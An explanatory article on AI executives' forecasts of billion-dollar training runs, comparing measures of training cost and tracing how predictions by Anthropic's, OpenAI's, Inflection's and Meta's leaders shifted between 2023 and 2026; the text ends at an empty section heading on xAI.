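# AI executives' predictions of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion training runs

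## What does it mean for a training run to cost a billion dollars?

Between 2023 and 2025, the leaders of five American AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Inflection, Meta and xAI) publicly predicted when training a single AI model would cost $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion. Several of the dates they gave have passed. The predictions matter to outsiders because the price of training limits who can build the most capable systems. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute Epoch AI and Stanford University, argued that only the best-funded organisations could afford billion-dollar training runs.

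The executives put prices on different things. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, spoke in August 2023 of a "$10 billion model" by 2025. In 2024 he put the cost of a single training run at close to $1 billion. Sam Altman, the CEO of OpenAI, told Stanford students in spring 2024 that he did not care whether his company burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year (Fortune, 2024). The cost of a training run, the cost of a model and a company's total spending can differ by a factor of ten at the same company in the same year.

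### What happens in a training run

The models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. In training, software feeds the network a passage of text, measures the error in its prediction of the next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. A training run is one continuous job in which thousands of chips repeat this step together for weeks or months.

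Training has two main stages, pre-training and post-training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2024) pre-trained DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). It then post-trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards its better answers. Post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.8 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). That share is a poor guide to newer models because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. From here on, "final training run" means the run or runs that directly produce a released model, including both stages.

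A run that fails after two months wastes a great deal of money, so developers first train small versions of the model, generate artificial data, and try out ideas at growing scale. Sometimes they train whole models that they never release. Epoch AI separates these experiments, often called "derisking runs", from the final run when it estimates what a model cost. The experiments can take up most of a project. Cottier and colleagues noted that the final run of the largest version of BLOOM, an openly published language model from 2022, used only 37 percent of the project's energy.

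### Four meanings of "cost"

Suppose a company owns its chips. When a run ends the chips are still there, worth somewhat less than before, and the run should bear only the value they lost in the meantime, plus the electricity. This is the amortised cost. To calculate it, Cottier and colleagues took the purchase price of a chip with its share of the servers and networking, marked that price down for the chip's age when the run began, and then charged the run for the further loss of value while it lasted. They tied the loss of value to the pace at which newer chips offer more computation per dollar, which leaves a chip with about 72 percent of its value after a year. Their formula for the hardware is approximately

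amortised cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of depreciation. By this formula a hundred-day run uses up about 9 percent of what the chips were worth on its first day.

Rental cost is simply the number of chip-hours multiplied by the market price of renting a chip for an hour. DeepSeek multiplied its 2.8 million chip-hours by $2 and got about $5.6 million, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments. Rental prices generally overstate what large developers pays, because they either own their hardware or negotiate private rates. Across the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, rental estimates averaged about twice the amortised ones, but the ratio varies by model. For xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI reached $490 million by both methods.

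Research compute is all the computing that a company buys to develop its models, including final training runs, experiments, synthetic data generation and unreleased models. Estimates of how far it exceeds the final runs depend on what is counted. Cottier and colleagues looked at the development of one model at a time and put the total at 1.2 to 4 times the final run, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence came from a few older models, including GPT-3 and BLOOM, and from Meta's general use of its machines. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked at whole companies and found a much larger multiple. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took roughly a tenth of about $5 billion in research compute spending. Part of the gap between the two estimates probably reflects real growth in experimentation. Part of it arises because a company-wide total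 includes basic research that serves many models, and outsiders have no good way to divide that research among them.

Cluster cost is the full price of the data centre and the chips inside it. It produces the largest numbers and is the easiest to mistake for the price of a run. A cluster operates for years and may train many models, run experiments and process customers' queries in that time, so charging all of it to one run overstates the cost of that run.

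None of the four measures includes salaries. When Cottier and colleagues added research staff to the amortised cost of four well-known models, staff compensation, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total.

### What GPT-4 cost

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the natural baseline for predictions that began that year. OpenAI has not published its accounts for the model. In Meyer's report, Altman put the training cost at "more than" $100 million but did not explain what the sum covered. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) used Epoch AI's data to estimate the cost from cloud rental prices. The other figures come from Cottier and colleagues.

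| What the figure covers | GPT-4 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware and energy | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Final run, rental cost | $78 million | Stanford HAI |
| Whole development, amortised hardware | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| "Training cost", not defined | more than $100 million | Altman |
| Purchase of the chips, servers and networking | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

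The highest figure is twenty times the lowest, although all five are for the same model. Even the $800 million is less than the full cost of a cluster, because it excludes the building and its power supply.

Altman's number best fits the cost of developing the whole model. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of development costs in the four cases that Cottier and colleagues broke down, so $90 million of hardware would imply a total of roughly $140 million to $190 million, including staff and energy. But he may have meant only the final run. Cottier and colleagues say the true cost for models of this type could be 0.3 to 4 times their central amortised estimate, which for GPT-4 gives a range of about $12 million to $160 million. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which he meant.

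How bold a forecast looks depends on which estimate of GPT-4's cost it is compared with. A $1 billion run would cost ten times as much as GPT-4 by Altman's figure and twenty-five times as much by the amortised one. A run at ten times the amortised figure would therefore cost only $400 million.

### One gigawatt for a hundred days

By 2026, costs had grown so large that the most convenient measure of a data centre's scale was its electrical capacity. One gigawatt is somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average. A typical AI data centre of that size costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to a May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

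Those two numbers are enough to estimate the cost of a run. If everything in the building lasts five years, the purchase price works out to $7.6 billion a year, and operating costs bring the total to $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI reached the same annual figure with a more careful calculation that uses separate lifetimes for servers and buildings and includes the cost of capital. A hundred-day run that occupies the entire site takes 27 percent of a year, so it costs about $2.3 billion, or 6 percent of what the site cost to build.

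Scaling the result up and down gives a rough key to the executives' numbers:

| Cost of a 100-day run | Power needed | Cost of building the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.43 gigawatts | $16 billion |
| $2.3 billion | 1 gigawatt | $38 billion |
| $6 billion | 2.6 gigawatts | $100 billion |
| $10 billion | 4.3 gigawatts | $163 billion |
| $100 billion | 43 gigawatts | $1.6 trillion |

The calculation depends on several simplifying assumptions, the most important being how long the equipment lasts. If servers and networking last only three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion and the hundred-day run to $3.6 billion; if they last seven, the figures fall to about $7 billion and $1.9 billion. Electricity matters far less, since all operating costs together are about a tenth of the annual cost. Epoch AI also assumed that a large American cloud company owns the site, fills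 it with one type of Nvidia server and buys its power from the grid. A developer that rents would also pay the owner's profit, and a site that generates its own power would probably cost more to build. Cost also doesn't rise in exact proportion to size, so the bottom row of the table is much less certain than the top one.

A hundred days is also a convention, though a reasonable one. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, was trained for between 90 and 165 days. Earlier runs were often shorter, with a median of about 33 days in the data of Cottier and colleagues. A developer willing to wait could spend $10 billion on one run with far less power, since 1.2 gigawatts for a full year costs the same as 4.3 gigawatts for a hundred days. But the model would arrive later, and newer chips would have begun to overtake the ones it was trained on.

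No single site could supply 4.3 gigawatts in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in operation, at about 1.04 gigawatts. The three largest operating sites total about 2.8 gigawatts. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. A hundred-day, $10 billion run in 2026 would therefore have needed several sites to devote all their chips to one model. Companies do not normally use their data centres that way, and Epoch AI notes that a facility can run many workloads at once or divide its machines among several users.

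Readers can therefore infer little about the cost of a run from a cluster announcement alone. In April 2024 Meyer mentioned "Stargate", a $100 billion data centre project that Microsoft was reportedly considering with OpenAI. At 2026 prices, $100 billion would buy about 2.6 gigawatts of capacity, and a hundred-day run using all of it would cost about $6 billion. A $100 billion run of the same length would need more than forty times the capacity of New Carlisle.

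## What did Anthropic's leaders predict, and how did their dates move?

In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected $1 billion models in 2024 and thought a $10 billion model might follow in 2025. By November 2024 he had moved the date for passing $10 billion to 2026 and had begun to mention $100 billion, though as the price of a cluster rather than a model. He usually spoke of what "models" cost without explaining which expenses he was counting.

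### 2023: a hundredfold increase in two years

Anthropic's first large figure in 2023 was a fundraising target of up to $5 billion over two years. It appeared in company documents that TechCrunch obtained in April, which also described plans to challenge OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries, as VentureBeat reported the next day. Anthropic had by then announced about $1 billion in funding. The $5 billion would have had to pay for salaries and customer service as well as computing, so it can't be used as an estimate of what a model would cost.

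In August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) interviewed Amodei at length in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. The interview's full title includes the words "$10 Billion Models", but Patel brought up the number in their exchange about Anthropic's prospects. He asked how the company would keep pace in two or three years, when its giant competitors were doing "$10 billion training runs". Amodei did not dispute the figure and described three possibilities. Anthropic could stop trying to match the leaders, it could find the money and accept the compromises, or the models might be dangerous enough by then that companies or governments would decide to slow down.

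Earlier in the same conversation, he said he expected spending on the largest models to rise by something like a factor of 100, but he gave no date. He also agreed that GPT-4 and Claude 2 had cost very roughly $100 million each, so a 100-fold increase would bring the cost to the same $10 billion. He added that this was what the economy would do "left to itself", and that concerns about safety might prevent it.

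He also predicted that networks of data centres would come to cost as much as aircraft carriers. A new American carrier costs more than $10 billion. He gave a sum of that size for a single training run in the same interview, but many runs would share the data centres' buildings and chips. At 2026 prices, a $10 billion site would support a hundred-day run costing about $600 million.

Amodei was more definite elsewhere. Meyer quotes a remark from the same month in which he suggested that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024, and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". He gave more detail in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha 2023), a conversation with the investor Anjney Midha that Midha's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, posted on September 25. Amodei said the most expensive models of the day cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He thought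 several developers would probably have models costing on the order of $1 billion in 2024. For 2025 he expected models "on the order of several billion, perhaps even $10B".

In that last phrase, Amodei said he expected a model in 2025 to cost several billion dollars, and $10 billion was the most he thought it might cost. But in the next sentence he called the whole increase a "factor of 100", which is true only of the $10 billion figure, since going from $100 million to $4 billion is a factor of 40.

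It is also hard to tell which costs he had in mind. Half to double $100 million is $50 million to $200 million, and both the rental cost of GPT-4's final run and the hardware cost of the model's whole development fall within that range.

### 2024: "ten or a hundred billion"

The $1 billion model had been predicted for 2024, and in April of that year Amodei said that models then in training were "closer in cost to $1 billion" and would come out in late 2024 or early 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten* quotes his remarks to the journalist Ezra Klein. He said existing models had cost about $100 million to train, within a factor of two or three, and that the cost would move "more towards $5 or $10 billion" in 2025 and 2026.

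Both predictions had become slightly looser since September. The $10 billion prediction now covered a two-year period and included $5 billion as an alternative. The $1 billion prediction was now only for a cost "closer to" $1 billion. On a scale of powers of ten, which Amodei tends to use, anything above about $320 million is closer to $1 billion than to $100 million.

A few months later he was a guest on *In Good Company*, the podcast of Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He again put current costs at $100 million for existing models and something like $1 billion for those in training, but this time he also mentioned $100 billion. Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* printed the full sentence containing that figure.

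Amodei was explaining how capable AI might become in the sentence that starts "I think if we go to ten or a hundred billion". He saw "a good chance" of models that are better than most humans at most things if spending reached that level and if algorithms and chips both continued to improve.

However, he interrupted the first condition with an aside: "I think that will happen in 2025, 2026, maybe 2027". This was a forecast, and reporters had good reason to treat it as one. But he had said ten *or* a hundred billion, so a single $10 billion model in 2027 would make the statement true. Starting from $1 billion in 2024, this would take little more than a doubling of costs each year, while a $100 billion model in 2026 would take a tenfold increase each year. A forecast that covers both outcomes is very hard to get wrong.

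News outlets mostly resolved the ambiguity in favour of the larger number, and they did it in different ways:

- Tom's Hardware ran the whole quotation under a headline with the words "$100 billion models coming". The article ended by judging "Anthropic's $100 billion estimate" to be on track, although the estimate was half of an alternative and the company had not issued it.
- ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?* changed "or" to "and". In its paraphrase, costs would hit "the $10 billion and $100 billion mark" over the three years. When it quoted the conditional, it put an ellipsis where the dates had been. Its opening sentence gave yet another version, in which costs could reach $100 billion "over the next decade".
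- Entrepreneur kept the dates and cut the conditions about algorithms and chips. In the shortened quotation, spending alone is enough to produce models that outperform most people.

ITPro's two versions put the same $100 billion at either 2027 or some time before 2034. Only the earlier date appeared in quotation marks.

The coverage also made Amodei sound surer than he was. Dubach reports in *Two Anthropics* that when Tangen asked about the timing of scaling, Amodei replied that although he had invented AI scaling, he did not know much about that either, and added, "I can't predict it." That reply fits the loose range he actually gave better than a firm three-year timetable for a hundredfold rise in costs.

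### Did he mean models or clusters?

In November 2024, Lex Fridman asked Amodei in *Transcript for Dario Amodei* whether the expense of "building bigger and bigger data centers" might limit progress. Amodei guessed that most of the leading companies were operating at a scale of roughly $1 billion, plus or minus a factor of three. He thought they would reach a few billion in 2025 and might exceed $10 billion in 2026. By 2027, he said, there would probably be "ambitions to build hundred billion dollar clusters".

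The figures don't all refer to the same thing. He said the first covered "the models that exist now or are being trained now", which suggests the price of a model. He didn't specify what the 2025 and 2026 figures referred to, and the 2027 figure is for clusters.

Two publications interpreted Amodei's figures differently. DCD, a data centre trade publication, presented the whole series as a discussion of how large clusters would become. Marketing AI Institute presented the first three figures as the cost of a training run and only the last as the cost of a cluster. The institute's version follows Amodei's wording more closely, but "training run" is its own phrase, and Amodei spoke of models and scale in his answer.

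At 2026 prices, a hundred-day run uses up about 6 percent of what its site cost to build. If all four figures are cluster costs, a $1 billion cluster would support a run of about $60 million, and even a $3 billion cluster, the top of his range, would support only a $180 million run. Yet Amodei had been saying since 2023 that existing models cost about $100 million, and a few months before the Fridman interview he had said that those in training cost closer to $1 billion. On this reading, he would have been describing much cheaper models than those he described to Klein and Tangen.

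If the first three figures are the costs of runs, a run of more than $10 billion in 2026 would need a cluster worth more than $160 billion. But Amodei predicted that companies would only be aspiring to $100 billion clusters in 2027. The conflict is smaller if he meant rental prices, which have averaged about twice the amortised cost, because $10 billion of rented computing would then correspond to a cluster worth roughly $80 billion. It is also smaller if the run lasts much longer than a hundred days, or if the $10 billion includes experiments.

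Neither reading gives a consistent series of figures. Amodei was probably thinking in orders of magnitude, starting with models, as he always did, and ending with clusters because Fridman had asked about them. The interview is reasonable evidence that he expected spending of every kind to grow about tenfold between 2024 and 2026, but poor evidence for the cost of a single training run in any given year.

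Amodei's 2027 figure is the one most likely to be misread as a prediction of a $100 billion training run, but it refers to the cost of a cluster. At 2026 prices, a $100 billion cluster would support a hundred-day run costing about $6 billion, so confusing the two overstates the cost of the run by a factor of sixteen. Amodei said that in 2027 companies would have ambitions to build such clusters, which they may finish years later. He added, "I think all of that actually will happen", so he was forecasting the clusters as well as reporting companies' plans, but he gave no year for their completion.

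### The $10 billion date kept its distance

In March 2025, in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Amodei recalled that he and his colleagues first measured the benefits of scale when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. He said they forecast that the trend would hold for models costing $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, "which now we're getting to". He may have meant that the industry was approaching $10 billion, or only that it was moving up through these amounts.

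The statements so far line up as follows.

| Date | Speaking to, or quoted in | Cost of models at the time | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Patel | about $100 million | – | a "factor of 100", no year | – | largest models |
| August 2023 | Meyer | – | 2024 | 2025 ("may") | – | model |
| September 2023 | Amodei and Midha | $100 million, within a factor of 2 | 2024 | 2025 ("perhaps") | – | models |
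| April 2024 | Klein, in The Decoder | $100 million, within a factor of 2 or 3 | late 2024 or early 2025 | 2025 and 2026 ("$5 or $10 billion") | – | models |
| Mid-2024 | Tangen, in Tom's Hardware | $100 million | in training already | 2025 to 2027 | 2025 to 2027, as the alternative to $10 billion | models |
| November 2024 | Fridman | $1 billion, within a factor of 3 | reached already | 2026 ("may") | 2027, as an ambition | models, then clusters |
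| March 2025 | CFR | – | – | "now we're getting to" | – | models |

Amodei's date for the $1 billion training run hardly moved. He had predicted 2024, and during that year he told interviewers that models costing about that much were in training. His only revision was to allow for some releases in early 2025.

Between September 2023 and November 2024, his predicted date for the $10 billion model moved from 2025 to 2026. The model therefore remained almost as far off as before. The start of 2025 was fifteen months away when he made the first prediction, and the start of 2026 was about fourteen months away when he made the second.

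A kinder description is that his central forecast for 2025 stayed the same, at "several billion" in 2023 and "a few billion" in late 2024. He dropped only the optimistic extreme, the possibility that costs would reach $10 billion that year, as a sensible forecaster would when the date came nearer. Both descriptions are accurate, and which matters more depends on whether his audience had planned around several billion dollars or $10 billion.

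His figure for current costs also rose tenfold in a few months, from $100 million in the Tangen interview to $1 billion in the Fridman interview. This is partly because he gave Tangen separate figures for existing models and models in training, but gave Fridman one figure for both.

The growth rates do not quite match the dates either. Going from $1 billion models in 2024 to $10 billion models in 2026 means that costs roughly triple each year. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that the amount the industry was willing to spend on models had been rising by "something like 10X a year", while the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. At a tenfold rate, $1 billion models in 2024 would have led to $10 billion models in 2025, a date he had stopped giving by then.

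That evening Amodei also distinguished the cost of training a model from the cost of the research around it, which his forecasts usually did not do. Michael Froman, the council's president, asked about DeepSeek, whose low published training cost had alarmed American investors two months before. Amodei answered that DeepSeek had spent a few million dollars on its model, that American companies' spending was not out of line with this, and that DeepSeek, like Anthropic, had spent billions on the research and effort around the model. Yet in the same conversation he spoke of models that cost up to $10 billion to train. He may have been comparing a very large future model with a capable but modest existing one. Or he may at times have used "cost to train" to mean the cost of the whole research effort, in which case the $10 billion forecasts are much less dramatic than they sound.

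At the event, Amodei also estimated that the AI industry would probably need about 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2027. A hundred-day training run costing $100 billion would take about 43 gigawatts at 2026 prices. One such run would therefore use most of the additional power he estimated for the whole industry, leaving little for anything else, including serving customers.

### From the price of a model to compute per year

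Amodei returned to Patel's podcast in February 2026. By then Anthropic was a large buyer of computing power and had annualised revenue of about $10 billion. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked why Amodei was not buying far more computing power, given that he expected AI to reach genius level within a few years.

Amodei put the industry's construction in 2026 at 10 to 15 gigawatts and expected that figure to triple each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. He estimated that each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. That is somewhat above the $8.5 billion Epoch AI calculated for a company that owns its data centre, and the gap is about what one would expect if Amodei meant the cost of renting. At his prices, a $10 billion run lasting a hundred days would use between 2.4 and 3.7 gigawatts.

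He then explained why he was holding back. Developers must reserve data centres a year or two before they use them. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous two years, and if that continued it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If the company ordered $1 trillion a year of computing on that assumption and revenue came to $800 billion, it would go bankrupt, and he knew of no hedge that could save it. The same would happen if growth were fivefold, or if the expected advance in AI arrived a year late. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) led with this warning and contrasted Anthropic's plans with the hundreds of billions that the largest cloud companies were committing each year.

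Later, in an example about profit, Amodei asked Patel to imagine a single model that cost $1 billion to train last year. This year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns $2 billion over its life. But the company is also spending $10 billion this year to train the next model, so it loses money even though each model is profitable.

Taken literally, the example would put a $1 billion model in 2025 and a $10 billion model in 2026, and the 2026 date matches the one Amodei had given Fridman. The example doesn't belong in the table because he called its numbers stylised and had explained earlier in the discussion that he was inventing figures to avoid revealing information about Anthropic. It uses a tenfold increase so that the next model costs far more than the last one earns. The company would break even with a threefold increase and make a profit with a twofold one.

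In another of his hypothetical examples, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing, half on serving customers and half on training and research. He thought that beyond about $50 billion a year, extra research spending would bring diminishing returns, and that the money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. A single $100 billion model would take up this company's training and research computing budget for two years.

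He also expected the escalation to end. Computing capacity was tripling each year, and it could not outgrow the economy forever. His optimistic estimate was that an economy transformed by AI would grow 10 to 20 percent a year. Eventually, he said, a developer would spend about as much on its next model as on its current one. He did not say how much that would be.

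## What did the leaders of OpenAI, Inflection, Meta and xAI predict?

Amodei usually gave a price and a year together, but the leaders of OpenAI, Inflection, Meta and xAI rarely did. Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk spoke mostly about annual budgets, data centres and numbers of chips, and in their best-known remarks none of them said what a single training run would cost in a given year. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection gave a price and a period only to reject someone else's forecast, saying in September 2023 that a $10 billion training run was at least five years away.

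### OpenAI: rising costs without a figure

Altman came closest to forecasting the cost of models in late April 2024, when he spoke at Stanford University with Ravi Belani, a lecturer there. Stanford eCorner published the transcript as *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). Belani said he had heard that GPT-3 cost $100 million and GPT-4 $400 million, and he invited Altman to correct him, but Altman did not. Belani then asked whether the cost would keep growing with each new model, and Altman said "Yes". Asked whether it would grow multiplicatively, he said "Probably."

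Belani's numbers are a poor guide to what Altman had in mind. Meyer cites an estimate by the cloud provider Lambda that GPT-3 cost a little over $4.6 million to train, less than a twentieth of the sum Belani had heard. Altman had said GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million. The cost rose fourfold between the two models by Belani's figures, and more than twentyfold by Lambda's and Altman's.

Altman gave no release dates and no growth factor, without which his answer is almost impossible to check. Going from $100 million to $10 billion would take seven generations if costs doubled with each one, but only two if they rose tenfold. He was also unwilling to predict a date for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), and told Belani he had given up trying.

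Altman said in that talk that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, but that is not a forecast either. Belani had just told him that the company burned $520 million in the previous year, so Altman started from roughly that figure and multiplied it by ten twice to make a point. "Burn" also means the cash a company loses after counting its revenue. A company that spends $10 billion on computing and earns $10 billion burns nothing, so Altman's figures don't limit what OpenAI might spend on training.

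Altman said he didn't care how much OpenAI spent, as long as it could find a way to pay its bills and stayed on course to create far more value for society than it spent. Fortune printed only the condition about the bills, which made him sound more careless than he was.

Altman's later numbers were much larger, but they were for buildings and equipment. In January 2025 he announced Stargate, a planned four-year, $500 billion infrastructure venture, at the White House with the heads of SoftBank and Oracle. (It shares its name with the $100 billion project reported in 2024.) In August 2025 he told reporters to expect OpenAI to spend "trillions of dollars" on data centre construction in the "not very distant future", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Expects to Spend ‘Trillions’ on Infrastructure* (2025). He did not yet know how to raise the money, and suggested that OpenAI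 might design a new kind of financial instrument for it.

At 2026 prices, $500 billion would buy about 13 gigawatts of data centres. A single training run that used all of them for 100 days would cost about $30 billion. A $100 billion run of the same length would need about $1.6 trillion of infrastructure, so "trillions" would be enough to make one physically possible. Altman did not say that OpenAI intended to use its data centres that way, and they would also have to serve ChatGPT users.

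### Inflection: a $10 billion run "does not add up"

Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind before starting Inflection with the investor Reid Hoffman in 2022. Inflection had about 40 people and more than $1 billion in investment, and was building a conversational assistant called Pi. In September 2023, the month his book *The Coming Wave* came out, Suleyman talked to Rob Wiblin for an hour on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

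Without being asked about the cost of training, he said there would be "mega multibillion-dollar training runs" at some point, but they were further away than people realised. People talked about a $10 billion training run, he said, but "that math does not add up", and such a run was "many years away, five years away, at least". A $10 billion run before September 2028 would prove this prediction wrong. In the same month as the prediction, Amodei told Midha that a model might cost as much as $10 billion in 2025.

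Suleyman's reason was that he couldn't see how anyone would "squeeze $10 billion worth of training into six months". He thought a run would have to last something like three years to use that much. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price that DeepSeek later used, renting one chip for six months costs about $8,800, so it would take 1.1 million chips to spend $10 billion. At twice that price, it would still take more than half a million. Suleyman said that Inflection had 6,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading training chip of the time, and would have 22,000 by December.

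Wiblin wondered whether people were confusing computation with money. A run with 100 times as much computation would not cost 100 times as much, because chips improve in the meantime. Suleyman thought this was only part of the explanation, since each new generation of chips gives only two to three times as much computation per dollar.

That answer fits poorly with his prediction earlier in the interview that in the next three years developers would be training models "1,000x larger" than the current ones. He gave no price, but his own rule about chips allows a rough estimate. He seems to have measured size by computation, because he described GPT-4 as using five times as many arithmetic operations in training as GPT-3.5. If two new generations of chips arrived in those three years and each tripled the computation per dollar, a thousandfold increase in computation would raise the cost about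 111 times. GPT-4's amortised cost of $40 million would become $4.4 billion, and Altman's figure of $100 million would become $11 billion. If only one generation arrived and it doubled the computation per dollar, the cost would be $20 billion to $50 billion.

So his size forecast implied a run costing between $4 billion and $50 billion by September 2026, but his cost forecast ruled out a $10 billion run before 2028. Both can be true only if the cost is near the bottom of that range. The cost forecast deserves more weight because he gave a reason for it and was contradicting a popular view, whereas he mentioned the thousandfold figure only in passing, in an answer about the danger of publishing powerful models.

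He also said that within 18 months Inflection, with the computing it had, would have models 100 times larger than the current frontier models. The chips he listed could not have done this in one run of ordinary length. Renting 22,000 H100s for six months at $2 an hour costs about $190 million, two and a half times the rental estimate for GPT-4. Because the H100s were better than GPT-4's chips, the run would have used perhaps five to seven times GPT-4's computation. Reaching 100 times would have taken at least fourteen times as many chips, or a run several years long. Wiblin later described the plan as a run "10x or 100x larger" than GPT-4's, and Suleyman did not object to the wider range.

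Even the chip counts don't quite fit together. Suleyman said that Inflection was adding 1,000 to 2,000 H100s a month, which would have raised its total from 6,000 to about 14,000 by the end of December, well short of 22,000. He may have been expecting one large delivery. But he deliberately gave numbers that outsiders could test. He told Wiblin that Inflection disclosed its computing power so that people could work out what it could train, and that Google DeepMind should do the same.

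### Meta: someone else's $10 billion model

Zuckerberg appeared on Patel's podcast on April 18, 2024, the day Meta released the first two Llama 3 models. Like Amodei's interview the year before, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg* has "$10B models" in its full title, and Patel again introduced the number. He asked whether Meta would "open source the $10 billion model", meaning publish its weights for anyone to use. Zuckerberg replied, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." When Patel pressed him, now referring to "$10 billion of R&D", Zuckerberg said Meta would have to evaluate the question over time.

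The exchange is evidence of Zuckerberg's attitude to publishing models. He did not say that Meta would train a model at that price, or when anyone would. Patel also asked first about a model and then about research and development, which can cost several times as much as the final training run.

Zuckerberg's own figures were for infrastructure. He thought models were likely enough to keep improving with scale to justify investing "$10Bs or $100B+" in building it, though he added that nobody in the industry could be sure. He later said Meta would spend tens of billions of dollars, or a hundred billion or more, "over time on all this stuff", but he didn't say by what year.

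"All this stuff" included much more than language models. Patel mentioned that Meta would have 350,000 graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, by the end of 2024. "That's the whole fleet," Zuckerberg answered. Meta trained its biggest models on two clusters of 22,000 or 24,000 chips, each about 7 percent of the planned fleet. It used much of the rest to choose posts and videos for people on Facebook and Instagram, or to run finished models for users. Zuckerberg had ordered chips in 2022 for Reels, Instagram's short-video feature, and had doubled the order in case Meta later needed them for something else.

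He was more precise about power, saying that many data centres of the time drew 50 or 100 megawatts and a big one might draw 150. He said nobody had yet built a one-gigawatt data centre and that it was only a matter of time, but "it's not going to be next year" (2025). He expected energy to hold companies back before money did, because new power plants and transmission lines need permits and take many years to build.

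This forecast was about sites, but a site's power capacity limits how much a run can cost. At 2026 prices, a hundred-day run costs about $350 million on a 150-megawatt site and $2.3 billion on a gigawatt one. Even on the gigawatt site, which Zuckerberg thought was more than a year away, a hundred-day run would therefore cost less than a quarter of Patel's $10 billion.

He also questioned what counts as training, since more and more of it might consist of models generating synthetic data for other models to learn from. He regarded that as closer to inference, the everyday use of a finished model, although he accepted that it was part of the broader training process. Two companies could do identical work and report different training costs if only one counted the synthetic data.

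Three months later, in Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg's Meta aims to rival OpenAI, Google with new Llama AI model* (July 23, 2024), Zuckerberg said that the Llama 3 models had cost "hundreds of millions of dollars" in computing power. "Going forward," he said, it would be "billions and many billions of dollars of compute". He did not give a year, name a model, or say whether the billions were for one model or for all of them.

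In the same interview, he said there was "a meaningful chance" that many companies were building too much and would later find they had spent billions of dollars more than they needed to. He still thought the spending was rational, because a company that fell behind would be out of position for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years.

On July 31, 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that training Llama 4 would probably take "almost 10x more" computation than Llama 3 had (Meta, *Second Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call*, 2024). He aimed to make Llama 4 the most advanced model in the industry in 2025. He expected later models to need even more computation, but said it was hard to predict the trend several generations out. He said he would rather build capacity too early than too late.

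If a unit of computation cost the same for both models, Zuckerberg's "almost 10x" and his "hundreds of millions" for Llama 3 imply a cost of $2 billion to $9 billion for Llama 4. An estimate based on the chips is lower. Renting a cluster of 24,000 chips for 100 days at $2 per chip per hour costs about $115 million, and ten times that is a little over $1.1 billion. The gap suggests that Zuckerberg's figure for Llama 3 covered more than a single 100-day run. He spoke of "models" in the plural, and he may also have been counting experiments or a higher price per chip.

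In Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), on October 30, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was training the Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, bigger than anything he had seen reported elsewhere. That is about four times the size of the clusters he had described to Dwarkesh Patel. If the chips ran at the same efficiency, a run with ten times the computation of a hundred-day run on one of those earlier clusters would take about 240 days on the new one.

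On that call Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, put the company's capital expenditure for 2024 at $38 billion to $40 billion. Press coverage tended to mention such totals alongside the cost of training. Fortune (2024) gave July's slightly wider range, remarked that training ever more advanced models is expensive, and then gave the Llama 4 quotation. But capital expenditure pays for servers, buildings and networks across the whole company. Li had also told investors in July that Meta was building its training capacity so that it could use that capacity to serve AI products or rank content instead, whenever that was more valuable.

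### xAI: chips for Grok, dollars for Tesla

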